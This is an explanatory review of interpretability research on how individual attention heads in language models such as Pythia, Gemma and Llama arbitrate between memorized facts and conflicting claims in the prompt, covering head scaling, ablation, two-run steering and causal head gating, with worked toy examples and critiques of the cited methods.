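The researchers drew 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt, taking ten of each from every tenth of the frequency range. They computed the scores in batches of five prompts. The heads' roles varied between batches, but several heads pushed consistently in one direction. The researchers scaled these heads' value vectors by a range of factors and kept the head and factor that switched the most answers in the intended direction.

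For Pythia-1.4B, the memory head was 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15) and its best factor was −0.7. At that factor, the model switched to the city in the prompt for 86 per cent of the prompts it had answered from memory. An appendix graph for the same head has −1.5 in its title, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, but both factors reverse the sign of the head's output. The in-context head is harder to identify because the paper labels it 19.14 in the sweep, 19.12 in the list of selected heads and 19.4 in the analysis of weights.

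With a different sample of prompts, the researchers selected head 11.11, and scaling it had a similar effect. Head 15.7 is therefore not the only head that can switch these answers, and their choice between the two depended partly on the sample.

They then applied the chosen heads and factors to all 62,992 prompts. Nearly all of these were new, but they had the same wording as the 200 tuning prompts and drew on the same set of countries and cities. The full run therefore tests whether the effect holds for new pairings of country and city, but not whether it holds for other kinds of facts.

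### What changed in the answers

| Intervention in Pythia-1.4B | In-context answers | Memorized answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 43% | 31% |
| Memory head reversed | 86.2% | 4% | 10% |
| In-context head strengthened | about 38% | about 23% | about 39% |

The last column is 100 minus the other two, and the bottom row is calculated from the changes that Yu and colleagues report. Their abstract gives 88 per cent instead of 86.2 for the reversed memory head, without explanation. The lower figure is safer to cite because the results section reports it for the full dataset, along with the values before the intervention.

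In-context answers rose by 60 percentage points but memorized answers fell by only 39, so about a third of the gain came from replies that had named neither city. In 77 per cent of those replies, the model had repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". The paper states that 83 per cent of these changed to the memorized answer when the head was reversed. That would be about 20 per cent of all prompts, but only 4 per cent of all prompts got the memorized answer after the reversal, so the researchers presumably meant the in-context answer.

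Reversing the head also changed the form of the replies. The share that began like the false statement, with "The capital of", the country's name and "is", rose from 13 per cent (7,961 replies) to 91 per cent (57,440), and 92 per cent of the latter went on to name the city from the prompt. The model was often copying the whole sentence, including the city. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, but say this needs further experiments. One could separate the choice of city from the choice of sentence by supplying the opening "The capital of Poland is" in every run and comparing the logits of the two cities at the next token.

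Reversing head 15.7 removed the effect of word frequency, so the shares of in-context and memorized answers were about the same for rare and common places. When the researchers instead scaled up the in-context head by a factor of 10, the frequency effects remained, and the intervention did little when the prompt's city was common. It also raised the share of replies with neither city by about 8 percentage points, which suggests some general damage.

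Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43 to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues think attention heads alone may not be enough to restore a memorized fact, since earlier work linked stored facts to the MLP layers.

### Why a negative factor is not removal

At α = −0.7, a head adds 70 per cent of its usual vector with the sign reversed, so a head that normally favours Warsaw now favours London. Suppose that the head contributes 2.5 logits to Warsaw's lead over London and the rest of the model contributes 1.0. Ignoring normalization and later responses to the change, the lead is as follows:

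| α | Head's contribution | Warsaw's total lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.50 | Warsaw |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 | Warsaw |
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Warsaw |
| −0.7 | −1.75 | −0.75 | London |

In this example, the model would still answer Warsaw without the head. It answers London only because the head's reversed output counts against Warsaw by more than the rest of the model can offset. A factor of −0.7 changes the head's contribution by 1.7 times its normal size, compared with 1.0 times for removal. It also reverses everything else the head writes, including anything unrelated to capitals. The changed answer is good evidence that the head's output can control the answer, but it can't show how much the answer normally depends on the head.

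Only the part of the curve between α = 1 and α = 0 bears on that dependence. Yu and colleagues plot the curve but give no percentage for α = 0 or any factor between 0 and 1. They swept the memory head on prompts that the model had already answered from memory, so the memorized share starts at or near 100 per cent and can only fall. The answers that replace Warsaw are therefore more informative. General damage should produce more replies with neither city, whereas weakening a head that specifically supports Warsaw should produce more replies with London. A sweep of matched control heads would help distinguish the two, but the paper doesn't include one.

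Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing heads in a related experiment, reported in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They used nearly the same prompts, keeping only countries whose capital the model knew. They replaced each head's output in turn with its output from a prompt that hid the relevant information, held the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the answer. They then set groups of heads to zero, choosing the group size on separate development prompts.

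| Model | In-context answers, before → after removing heads that favour memory | Memorized answers, before → after removing heads that favour the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 40.8% → 68.9% | 59.2% → 97.9% |
| GPT-J | 62.5% → 99.3% | 37.5% → 93.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% → 97.4% | 46.3% → 98.1% |

Removing a group of heads switched almost every answer in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, without reversing any head's output. Removing the heads that favour memory had a much smaller effect in GPT-2 XL. The last column also suggests that memorized answers are not inherently hard to restore. Yu and colleagues may have found it hard because they strengthened one memory head while the heads that copy from the prompt kept working. These results don't show what removing head 15.7 alone would do, since head 11.11 or others might compensate.

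### Geography in the head's weights

Yu and colleagues also examined the weights of head 15.7 to see what kind of information it writes. Multiplying a head's value matrix by its slice of the output projection gives a single matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. The researchers projected each output direction onto the vocabulary and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens.

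Many of the lists for head 15.7 are about places. One includes "Italian", "Italy", "Giovanni", "pasta" and "Naples", another "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and a third "Japan", "Singapore", "Taiwan" and "Tokyo". Others are mostly fragments such as "WM" and "mw", and one includes both "egg" and "Jets". The lists for the in-context head have no clear theme. Yu and colleagues conclude that head 15.7 promotes geographical information and does not represent truthfulness in general.

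This evidence is useful because it comes from the weights alone, so the wording of the capital questions can't have produced it. But it depends on reading lists of tokens by eye, and the lists for head 11.11 were harder to interpret, even though scaling that head had a similar effect. A stricter test would count how often the head's weights map a country to its own capital, as Elhelo and Geva do for other heads.

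The lists also can't show whether the head raises or lowers the tokens in them. Reversing both directions in a pair leaves the original matrix unchanged, so the sign of an output direction has no meaning by itself. A head that suppressed place names could produce the same lists as one that promoted them.

### The failure on CounterFact

If head 15.7 handled memorized facts in general, reversing it should also make the model repeat false statements about companies or people. Yu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, each with a false alternative. In one example, the model reads that Google developed the Apple A5, a computer chip, and has to complete a sentence about who created it. They kept only the facts that the model knew and reused the heads and factors from the capital questions without further tuning.

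Reversing the head's output did not make the model switch from memorized to in-context answers on the CounterFact prompts. Both kinds of answer became less common, and more answers matched neither. The researchers attribute this to the head's focus on geography. That explains why the model did not switch, but not why it gave more invalid answers. Reversing a head with no role in these facts should have little effect, so the increase suggests that the head's output still matters outside geography, or that reversing it disturbs the model in general. The two tasks also differ in form, since the capital prompts ask a question and the CounterFact prompts leave a sentence unfinished. Running the same prompts at factors between 0 and 1 would show whether a smaller change avoids the increase in invalid answers.

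Jin and colleagues were more optimistic about transfer, describing such heads as universal. They selected heads using capitals alone, then removed them on questions about official languages, the countries that places belong to, and continents. In Llama 2 7B, removing the heads that promote answers from memory raised the share of in-context answers from 80.3 to 99.9 per cent for languages, from 46.8 to 94.7 for countries and from 69.1 to 99.4 for continents. But all these relations concern geography, so the results are compatible with the failure on CounterFact.

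Two replications of a 2024 study by Ortu and colleagues, which used CounterFact prompts, also found that the effect of such heads depends on what the prompt is about. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the selected heads was ineffective in domains with few examples in the original dataset. It also found much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-2 small or Pythia-6.9B, which is a reason not to expect a counterpart of head 15.7 in every newer model. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a head's contribution depended more on the category of the answer than on the category of the subject, and that some heads switch between favouring the memorized answer and favouring the one in the context when the type of conflict changes.

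### Supplying Warsaw or suppressing London

A head can favour the memorized answer by suppressing copying from the prompt, which lowers London's score and leaves Warsaw ahead, without supplying Warsaw itself. Campregher and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on two heads that favour the true answer. They multiplied only the attention that these heads pay to the false answer in the prompt, so the rest of each head's output stayed the same. On 10,000 prompts, the model gave 412 true answers at the normal setting, 5,274 at a factor of 10 and 65 at a factor of 0. The model still mostly repeated the false answer when they changed random heads in the same layers by factors of up to 10.

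They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one. Strengthening the heads now reduced the share of correct answers, to below 90 per cent at a factor of 5 and below 70 per cent at a factor of 10, so the heads were suppressing copying whether the copied answer was right or wrong. Another result supports this reading. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71 per cent of the prompts whose subject already contained it, but on only 23 per cent of the others. Much of the apparent recall was therefore probably copying from another part of the prompt.

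The same explanation could apply to head 15.7. Reversing a head that suppresses copying would encourage copying, and Pythia-1.4B did begin to repeat the false sentence almost word for word when head 15.7 was reversed. The geographical tokens in the head's weights fit either account, because a head might recall place names or suppress them. A prompt that states the true capital would distinguish the two accounts, because strengthening the head should then make Warsaw more likely if the head supplies that answer and less likely if it suppresses copying.

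On either account, head 15.7 mainly affects geographical content, so "memory head" is too broad a name for it. The name came from tests on questions about capitals, where a head for memorized facts and a head for place names would give the same results. Distinguishing the two requires prompts from another domain, and on those prompts the head did not behave like a general head for memorized facts.

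## Heads that change roles when the conflict changes

The effect of scaling a head can depend on how the prompt presents a false claim, as well as on what the claim is about. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Removing some heads made the model follow the prompt more when the false claim was one sentence long, but less when it filled a paragraph. A label such as "memory head" may therefore hold for only one kind of prompt.

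### The idea of fixed roles

The labels come from Jin and colleagues, who divided the influential late heads into memory heads, which recall facts learned in training, and context heads, which retrieve facts from the prompt. They suggested that the two kinds play mutually exclusive roles when memory and prompt conflict. On average across the eight models they tested, removing context heads raised the share of memorized answers about capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the share of in-context answers from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Removing 5 per cent of a model's heads usually worked well, but that is a large group, 60 heads in GPT-2 XL.

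Jin and colleagues also reported that the effect held when they rewrote the false sentence as a longer document, but the results varied between models. Removing the heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of in-context answers on these documents from 52.8 to 91.3 per cent in GPT-2 XL, but slightly lowered it in Pythia-12B, from 35.4 to 33.3 per cent. The researchers warned that the removed heads might have other functions, and did not test how removing them affected the model's other abilities.

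### Three forms of the same question

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of six kinds of fact. It has about 200 questions each on capitals, official languages and company founders, and about 500 each on athletes' sports, company headquarters and book authors. Every question comes in three forms:

- The clean form is an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the capital city of France is".
- In a substitution conflict, a false sentence comes first and names Beijing as the capital.
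- In a coherent conflict, a fluent paragraph asserts and elaborates the false claim, and a question and an unfinished answer follow.

Only the true answer counts as correct, so a high score means the model ignored the false claim. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, Gemma-2b scored 78.1 per cent on clean questions, 11.3 on substitution conflicts and 0.2 on coherent conflicts. The researchers also tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 7B, Phi-2 and StableLM 2 1.6B. In five other test sets, the opposite behaviour counts as correct, such as ending a well-known proverb with an unexpected word that the prompt asks for.

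### The reversal

For the experiment on single heads, Li and colleagues used questions about capitals that Gemma-2b answered correctly in the clean form. They set one head's output to zero at a time and measured the average change in the probability of each answer. They then took the four heads whose removal most favoured the in-context answer in substitution conflicts, and removed the same heads in coherent conflicts:

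| Head removed | Substitution: in-context answer | Substitution: memorized answer | Coherent: in-context answer | Coherent: memorized answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

L9H3 and L13H5 reversed their effect on both answers, while L8H0 and L15H6 kept theirs. The paper calls all four "context heads", although removing them helped the in-context answer in substitution conflicts. They would be memory heads on those prompts under Jin and colleagues' definition.

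The reversal may not be specific to these two heads. When Li and colleagues removed the whole attention part or the whole MLP of a layer, nearly every removal lowered the probability of the memorized answer on clean prompts and raised it in coherent conflicts. This is probably partly because the probability starts high on clean prompts, where damage can mostly lower it, and near zero in coherent conflicts, where anything that disrupts copying from the paragraph can raise it. L9H3 and L13H5 follow this trend in coherent conflicts, while the two stable heads go against it. Removing matched control heads on the same prompts would show how much of the reversal would occur with any head.

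The two prompts differ in more than how persuasive the false claim is. In the example about France, the paragraph mentions Beijing three times instead of once, is much longer, and ends in a different question format. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, September 2026), a study of 31 models, reports that each of these differences can matter by itself. Stating the false claim twice instead of once raised the share of in-context answers to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model tested. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the claim and the question raised that share from 29 to 93 per cent. The head experiment therefore shows that the prompt can reverse a head's effect, but not which feature of the prompt does so.

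### How one head can favour both answers

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to what they call the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory (the facts stored in the model's weights). On this account, a single head raises the scores of both the memorized answer and the in-context answer, and the prompt determines which score it raises more.

They show that this is possible in a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. The toy model has to recall facts about a subject and also copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The first head records, at each position, which token came before it. The second uses this record to find the word to copy, but it also attends to the subject and writes the stored fact. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, it adds approximately these amounts to the logits of the two answers:

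$$\ell_{\text{context}} = \frac{C_3 e^{C_1}}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}, \qquad \ell_{\text{memory}} = \frac{C_4 e^{C_2}}{e^{C_1} + e^{C_2} + T - 2}$$

$C_1$ is the attention score of the word to copy, and $C_2$ is the attention score of the subject. $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly the head writes each answer. Li and colleagues also show that, under simplifying assumptions, ordinary training produces such a head.

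Multiplying the head's output by α multiplies its contributions to both logits by α, so a researcher can't reduce one kind of information without reducing the other. As a simplified example of how this leads to a reversal, suppose a head divides its attention equally among the subject and every mention of Beijing. It would add 3 to the Paris logit if it attended only to the subject, and 2 to the Beijing logit if it attended only to Beijing.

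| Mentions of Beijing | α | Added to Paris | Added to Beijing | Paris's lead from this head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 |

Halving the head's output makes "Paris" a less likely answer on the short prompt and a more likely one on the long prompt, even though the head's weights are the same. Reducing only the copied part would require a narrower intervention, such as changing the head's attention to the word "Beijing", as Campregher and colleagues did with the false answer in GPT-2 small.

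The toy model shows that superposition can arise, but not that L9H3 works this way. The head might write the same thing on both prompts while later layers respond to it differently. Measuring how much L9H3 adds directly to the logits of Paris and Beijing on each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

### Selecting heads with a consistent effect

Li and colleagues use their findings to build a method for steering a model towards either answer. It starts by selecting heads whose effect does not reverse:

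1. Take a few questions, each in the clean, substitution and coherent forms. To strengthen memory, the researchers used four questions about capitals.
2. For each head, replace its output $H$ with $H + \beta H$ at several positive values of β, and record the change in the probability of the desired answer each time. Repeat this with several negative values.
3. Add up the changes over the questions and the values of β, keeping the positive and negative values apart. Each head now has two scores for each of the three forms.
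4. Discard a head from the positive list if its positive score is below zero for any form, and from the negative list if its negative score is.
5. Add each remaining head's scores over the three forms and keep the top K in each list. K was 5 for the three smaller models and 10 for the three larger ones.

Since $H + \beta H = (1 + \beta)H$, the scaling factor is

$$\alpha = 1 + \beta$$

A β of −0.5 means α = 0.5, a β of −1 removes the head, and a β of −2 reverses it at full strength. When steering the model, Li and colleagues chose β from the whole numbers 0 to 5 for the positive list and 0 to −3 for the negative list. So α was 1 or more for heads on the positive list, and 1, 0, −1 or −2 for heads on the negative list. They never tested an α between 0 and 1, so the results give no direct evidence about weakening a head without removing it.

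The discarding step usefully excludes heads that help on one form of the question and clearly hurt on another, but it tests only the sign of a sum. If removing a head lowers the desired probability by 0.05 and reversing it raises the probability by 0.20, the head passes with a score of 0.15, although its response is not monotone. A head that scores 0.30 on one question and -0.05 on each of the other three also passes with 0.15. Li and colleagues say that using several factors ensures "quasi-monotonicity", but summing the results discards the information needed to check this.

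A head can also pass the filter by chance. If a head has no real effect and its three scores are independently as likely to be positive as negative, it passes one time in eight. The filter also rejects heads for even small losses. For example, a head that raises the memorized answer by 0.20 in both kinds of conflict but lowers it by 0.001 on clean prompts does not pass.

Four questions are a small sample for judging individual heads, though they seem to be enough for steering. The researchers varied the number of questions from one to ten in Gemma-2b and found similarly strong performance throughout. To study what a head does, one would keep the results for each question and each α separate and apply the tests for a monotone response to them. The heads that fail the filter are also worth studying, because they include the role-switching heads.

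### Why one run may not be enough

A head that helps alone may not help in a group. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the memorized answer in coherent conflicts, then removed several together on new questions:

| Heads removed | Probability of the memorized answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Top 1 | 0.12 |
| Top 3 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.14 |

A likely reason is that changing an early head alters the input to every later one, so the tenth head may produce a different output from the one used to rank it.

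The researchers compare two ways of applying the selected factors. Just Run Once (JuNE) scales every selected head during a single run. Just Run Twice (JuICE) first runs the unmodified model and saves the outputs of the selected heads. It then runs the model again and adds β times the saved output to each head's new output. If $H_1$ is a head's output in the unmodified run and $H_2$ is what it produces once earlier heads have changed, the results are

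$$\text{one run: } (1 + \beta)H_2 \qquad\qquad \text{two runs: } H_2 + \beta H_1$$

The saved outputs come from the same conditions as the selection scores, so they should be a more reliable guide to what each head contributes. The toy model illustrates the argument. With $e^{C_1} = 100$, $e^{C_2} = 10$, $C_3 = C_4 = 10$ and $T = 12$, and using β = −1, the logits are as follows:

| Intervention | In-context answer | Memorized answer |
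|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 0.83 |
| Both heads removed in one run | 0 | 0 |
| Both saved outputs subtracted in a second run | −7.86 | 3.93 |
| Only the first head removed | 0.48 | 4.76 |

The unmodified model gives the in-context answer. Removing both heads leaves it with no clear preference between the two answers. In the second run, the second head can't find the word to copy without the first head, so it mostly writes the stored fact. Subtracting the second head's output from the first run then lowers the in-context answer's score further, which leaves the memorized answer ahead. But the last row, calculated from the same equations, shows that removing the first head alone would also produce the memorized answer. The example proves that two runs can work better than removing both heads, but not that they are always necessary.

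The two-run method is also not strictly scaling, because its result is not a multiple of the head's current output unless $H_1$ and $H_2$ point in the same direction. It is closer to adding a steering vector computed from the same prompt, so the one-run results are the relevant evidence about scaling itself.

### The measured gains

The average scores across the six models and six kinds of fact, calculated from the averages that Li and colleagues report for each model, are:

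| Method | Clean | Substitution | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 73.1% | 20.5% | 0.4% |
| Instruction to rely on memory | 73.1% | 33.6% | 10.0% |
| Removing heads as in Jin and colleagues, 200 selection examples | 70.0% | 63.1% | 40.3% |
| The same, 4 selection examples | 69.1% | 57.4% | 24.3% |
| One run | 73.2% | 66.1% | 59.4% |
| Two runs | 75.9% | 74.1% | 70.2% |

Scaling in one run produces most of the gain. The second run adds 8 percentage points in substitution conflicts and 11 in coherent ones, where the gain ranges from 3 points in OLMo to 21 in Gemma-2b. When the goal was to follow the prompt, the unmodified models averaged 41.7 per cent. One run raised this to 50.3 per cent, slightly less than the 52.7 per cent reached by removing heads with the older method. Two runs raised it to 59.7 per cent.

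Clean accuracy did not fall on average, so the interventions did not generally damage the recall of facts. Li and colleagues did not scale matched control heads or test unrelated abilities, so they can't rule out damage elsewhere.

The selected heads also worked outside geography. With heads chosen on capitals alone, the two-run method raised Llama 3 8B's score on athletes' sports in coherent conflicts from 0 to 95.9 per cent, while the older removal method reached 14.1 per cent. Head 15.7 in Pythia-1.4B did not transfer to other facts in this way. The comparison is not direct, because the two-run method changes up to 20 heads in Llama 3 8B and chooses them for consistency across prompts.

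### What remains of the single-head claim

Yu and colleagues showed that reversing one head switches most of a model's answers about capitals. All their prompts about capitals had the same short form, so the result is compatible with role switching and does not show that the head has a fixed role. In Gemma-2b, two of the four most influential heads kept the direction of their effect when the prompt changed. Some heads may therefore have stable roles, but finding out requires testing each head on several kinds of prompt. A single head may also have limited influence when the false claim is persuasive. In coherent conflicts, removing the top-ranked head still left the memorized answer with a probability of only 0.12.

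Neurons are involved as well as heads. *MemoReason* (2026), a benchmark paper on memory and reasoning, cites 2025 work by Tighidet and colleagues on entropy neurons, which suppress copying from the prompt. Removing these neurons changed the models' behaviour when the prompt contained conflicting information. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) gives some support to the case for a small number of influential heads. It reports that, in models that process images, a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between an image and what the model learned in training, with attention favouring the image and the MLPs favouring memory.

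Fouilhé and colleagues' results show how much the choice of prompt could affect a head-scaling experiment, although they did not scale any heads themselves. In Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, the share of memorized answers about capitals rose from 0 per cent with Yu and colleagues' question format to 95 per cent when the question became an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". A scaling sweep that started at either extreme could detect movement in only one direction. Coherent passages raised the share of in-context answers in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 percentage points, whereas unrelated text raised it in some models and lowered it in others.

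A more direct test of role switching would be to sweep α from 1 to 0 for the same head on both forms of conflict, using questions on which neither answer starts near 0 or 100 per cent. If the head's role depends on the prompt, the log-probability difference between the two answers should rise on one form and fall on the other, and matched control heads should not show the same pattern.

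## Fitting a factor for every head at once: causal head gating

Testing heads one at a time is slow and can miss heads that matter only in combination. Causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2025, fits scaling factors for all of a model's heads at once. An optimizer adjusts the factors to improve the model's predictions of a set of texts, and the results sort the heads into those that help, hurt or make little difference. These labels predict the effect of switching heads off fairly well, but repeating the fit changes the labels of many heads.

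The method builds on two studies from 2019. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask variable of 1 or 0, where 0 switches the head off. In the encoder of a translation model (the part that reads the source sentence), switching off one head significantly changed translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of those changes were improvements. They then ranked heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each mask variable, and could remove 20 per cent of the heads in the translation model and 40 per cent in BERT without noticeable harm. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, learned the mask by multiplying each head's output by a gate and continuing training with a penalty on the number of open gates. The gates ended almost fully open or closed, and removing 38 of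 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a score of how closely a translation matches human ones, by only 0.15 points. Causal head gating keeps the model's weights frozen, whereas in this study the encoder's weights changed along with the gates, so the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed ones had done.

### One gate per head and two fits

Each head gets a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, where $l$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The gate is a scaling factor α that an optimizer chooses. The data can be any prompts $x$ with target texts $y$, including long worked solutions, and the researcher needs no hypothesis about what each head does. Nam and colleagues fit the gates by minimizing

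$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The sum over texts is the prediction loss, which is low when the model gives the target texts a high probability. The sum over heads is a penalty that uses the function $\sigma^{-1}(G) = \ln\frac{G}{1-G}$, which is negative for gates below 0.5 and positive above. A positive λ therefore rewards open gates, and a negative λ rewards closed ones. Nam and colleagues clip this function so that the prediction loss remains the main influence on the gates.

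The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0 to get a starting point.
2. Continue from that point with a positive λ, which pushes the gates towards 1. The result is $G^+$.
3. Return to the same starting point and continue with a negative λ, which pushes the gates towards 0. The result is $G^-$.

Two fits from unrelated starting points might select different groups of heads. Starting both fits from the same point makes it more likely that a difference between $G^+$ and $G^-$ comes from the penalty. The whole procedure takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters.

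### Three example heads

A simplified example shows why the method needs both fits. Suppose that the prediction loss changes in proportion to each gate, whatever the other gates are. Opening head A fully lowers the loss by 2, opening head B raises it by 2, and head C has no effect. If λ is 0.1 in one fit and −0.1 in the other, and the gates must stay between 0.02 and 0.98, they end at these values:

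| Head | λ = 0 | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation: $G^-$ | Interference: $1 - G^+$ | Irrelevance: $G^+(1 - G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (helps) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B (hurts) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| C (no effect) | its initial value | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

Head A stays open even when the penalty favours closing it, so it is a facilitating head. Head B stays closed even when the penalty favours opening it, so it is an interfering head. Head C follows the penalty in both directions, so it is irrelevant. Separating all three takes more than one fit, because A and C are both open in $G^+$, and B and C are both closed in $G^-$. With λ = 0, nothing moves head C's gate, so it could look like either of the others.

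The last three columns are the scores Nam and colleagues use. One passage of their paper swaps $G^+$ and $G^-$ in the irrelevance score, but that would make head C's score close to zero, so the formula shown here must be the intended one.

The same example shows that "irrelevant" doesn't quite mean "without effect". If opening a head fully lowers the loss by $a$, its gate in the $G^-$ fit comes to rest where the two pressures balance:

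$$a\,G(1 - G) = |\lambda|$$

Since $G(1-G)$ is never more than 0.25, such a point exists only if $a$ is at least $4|\lambda|$, which is 0.4 here. A head that lowers the loss by 0.3 would therefore end with the same gates as head C, even though it helps. The label depends on the strength of the penalty, and many heads that make small contributions can be labelled irrelevant.

### Switching heads off in order of score

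Nam and colleagues tested the method on four Llama 3 models: the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2, and a 3-billion version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were syntax questions from BIG-Bench, common-sense questions from CommonsenseQA, and mathematics problems with worked solutions from OpenMathInstruct-2. They fitted the gates ten times for each model and task, with a different random seed each time.

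To check the labels, they ranked the heads by each of the three scores. Starting from the $G^+$ gates, they went down each ranking for up to 50 heads and measured how the log-probability of the target text differed between setting the heads' gates to 0 and setting them to 1. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads left it almost unchanged, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no interfering heads were left in the ranking.

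This confirms that the scores predict causal effects, but only within the fitted mask. The rest of the model ran with the $G^+$ gates, which had already turned down the interfering heads, so a head may have a different effect in the unmodified model. The comparison with irrelevant heads is also a weak test, because the fit had already selected them for having little effect. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used a stricter control. It learned a joint mask of open and closed heads to find the heads that control whether a model reports the position of an injected signal. The mask selected about 3 to 4 per cent of the heads in three models, and on validation data these heads changed the reports more than equally large random sets from the same layers.

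Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with causal mediation analysis, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another and measures the change in the answer. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they used it to look for heads that infer a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from examples. They shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task, then restored one head's original output at a time. They ran similar tests for heads that apply abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third word repeats the first. In both sets of tasks, the heads that mediation analysis identified had much higher facilitation scores than the others (p < 10⁻⁸ and p < 10⁻¹⁵).

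This comparison used each head's highest facilitation score across 10 or 20 fits. Most heads facilitate in some fit, so this standard is generous, but it applied equally to both groups. The result therefore supports the scores, although it doesn't show that a single fit would find the same heads.

### How many heads a task needs

The average shares of heads with each score at 0.5 or above differed by task:

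| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 11.4% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, covers interfering heads and heads without a clear role. Nam and colleagues attribute the larger share of facilitating heads in mathematics to the complexity of the task. The form of the answers may also contribute. A worked solution includes ordinary English, arithmetic and mathematical notation, and a head that helps with any of these lowers the loss.

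The distributions of scores were very similar across the four models. For each task and each score, the correlation between any two models was at least 0.949 and averaged 0.992. This means that a model's heads divide in similar proportions for a given task, whatever the model's size or training. The correlations don't show that corresponding heads have the same role, because the models have different numbers of heads.

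### Ten fits with different heads

The proportions are much more stable than the roles of individual heads. Across all the tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of the ten fits, but few kept either role in all ten. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in all ten fits | Interfering in at least one |
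|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 0.0–0.2% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 0.0–0.6% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 0.1–1.3% | 13.8–47.2% |

Some heads switched between helping and hurting from one fit to another. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1 per cent of heads facilitated the syntax task in at least one fit and 57.2 per cent interfered with it in at least one. These shares add up to 129.3 per cent, so at least 29.3 per cent of heads must have done both.

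The labels are more consistent across fits than random selection would make them. If each fit picked 25.6 per cent of the heads at random, about 95 per cent would facilitate the syntax task at least once in ten fits, and almost none would do so every time. The observed figures are around 70 per cent and 1 per cent. For mathematics, random picks at the average rate would make only 0.16 per cent of heads facilitating in every fit, but Nam and colleagues found 18 to 38 per cent.

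Their explanation is that a model contains several groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Redundancy alone can produce this. Suppose that heads D and E carry the same information, and the loss rises by 2 only if both are closed:

$$\text{loss} = 2(1 - G_D)(1 - G_E)$$

In the fit that favours closed gates, either head's gate can close with little effect on performance while the other is open. Once one has closed, the other head becomes necessary. With λ = −0.1, one gate ends at about 0.95 and the other at 0.02, and which one stays open depends on a small difference at the start. D is therefore classified as facilitating and E as irrelevant in one fit, and the reverse in another. In the unmodified model, removing either head alone would have no effect, much as self-repair can hide a head's contribution in an ordinary ablation.

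A head can change from facilitating to interfering only if it depends on other heads in a different way. For example, a head that corrects another head's errors may help while the other head is active and hurt once the other head is closed. Han et al. (2025), in *Heads up! Large Language Models Can Perform Tasks Without Your Instruction*, also used masking to find groups of interdependent heads, and reported that suppressing heads outside a group can improve performance on the task.

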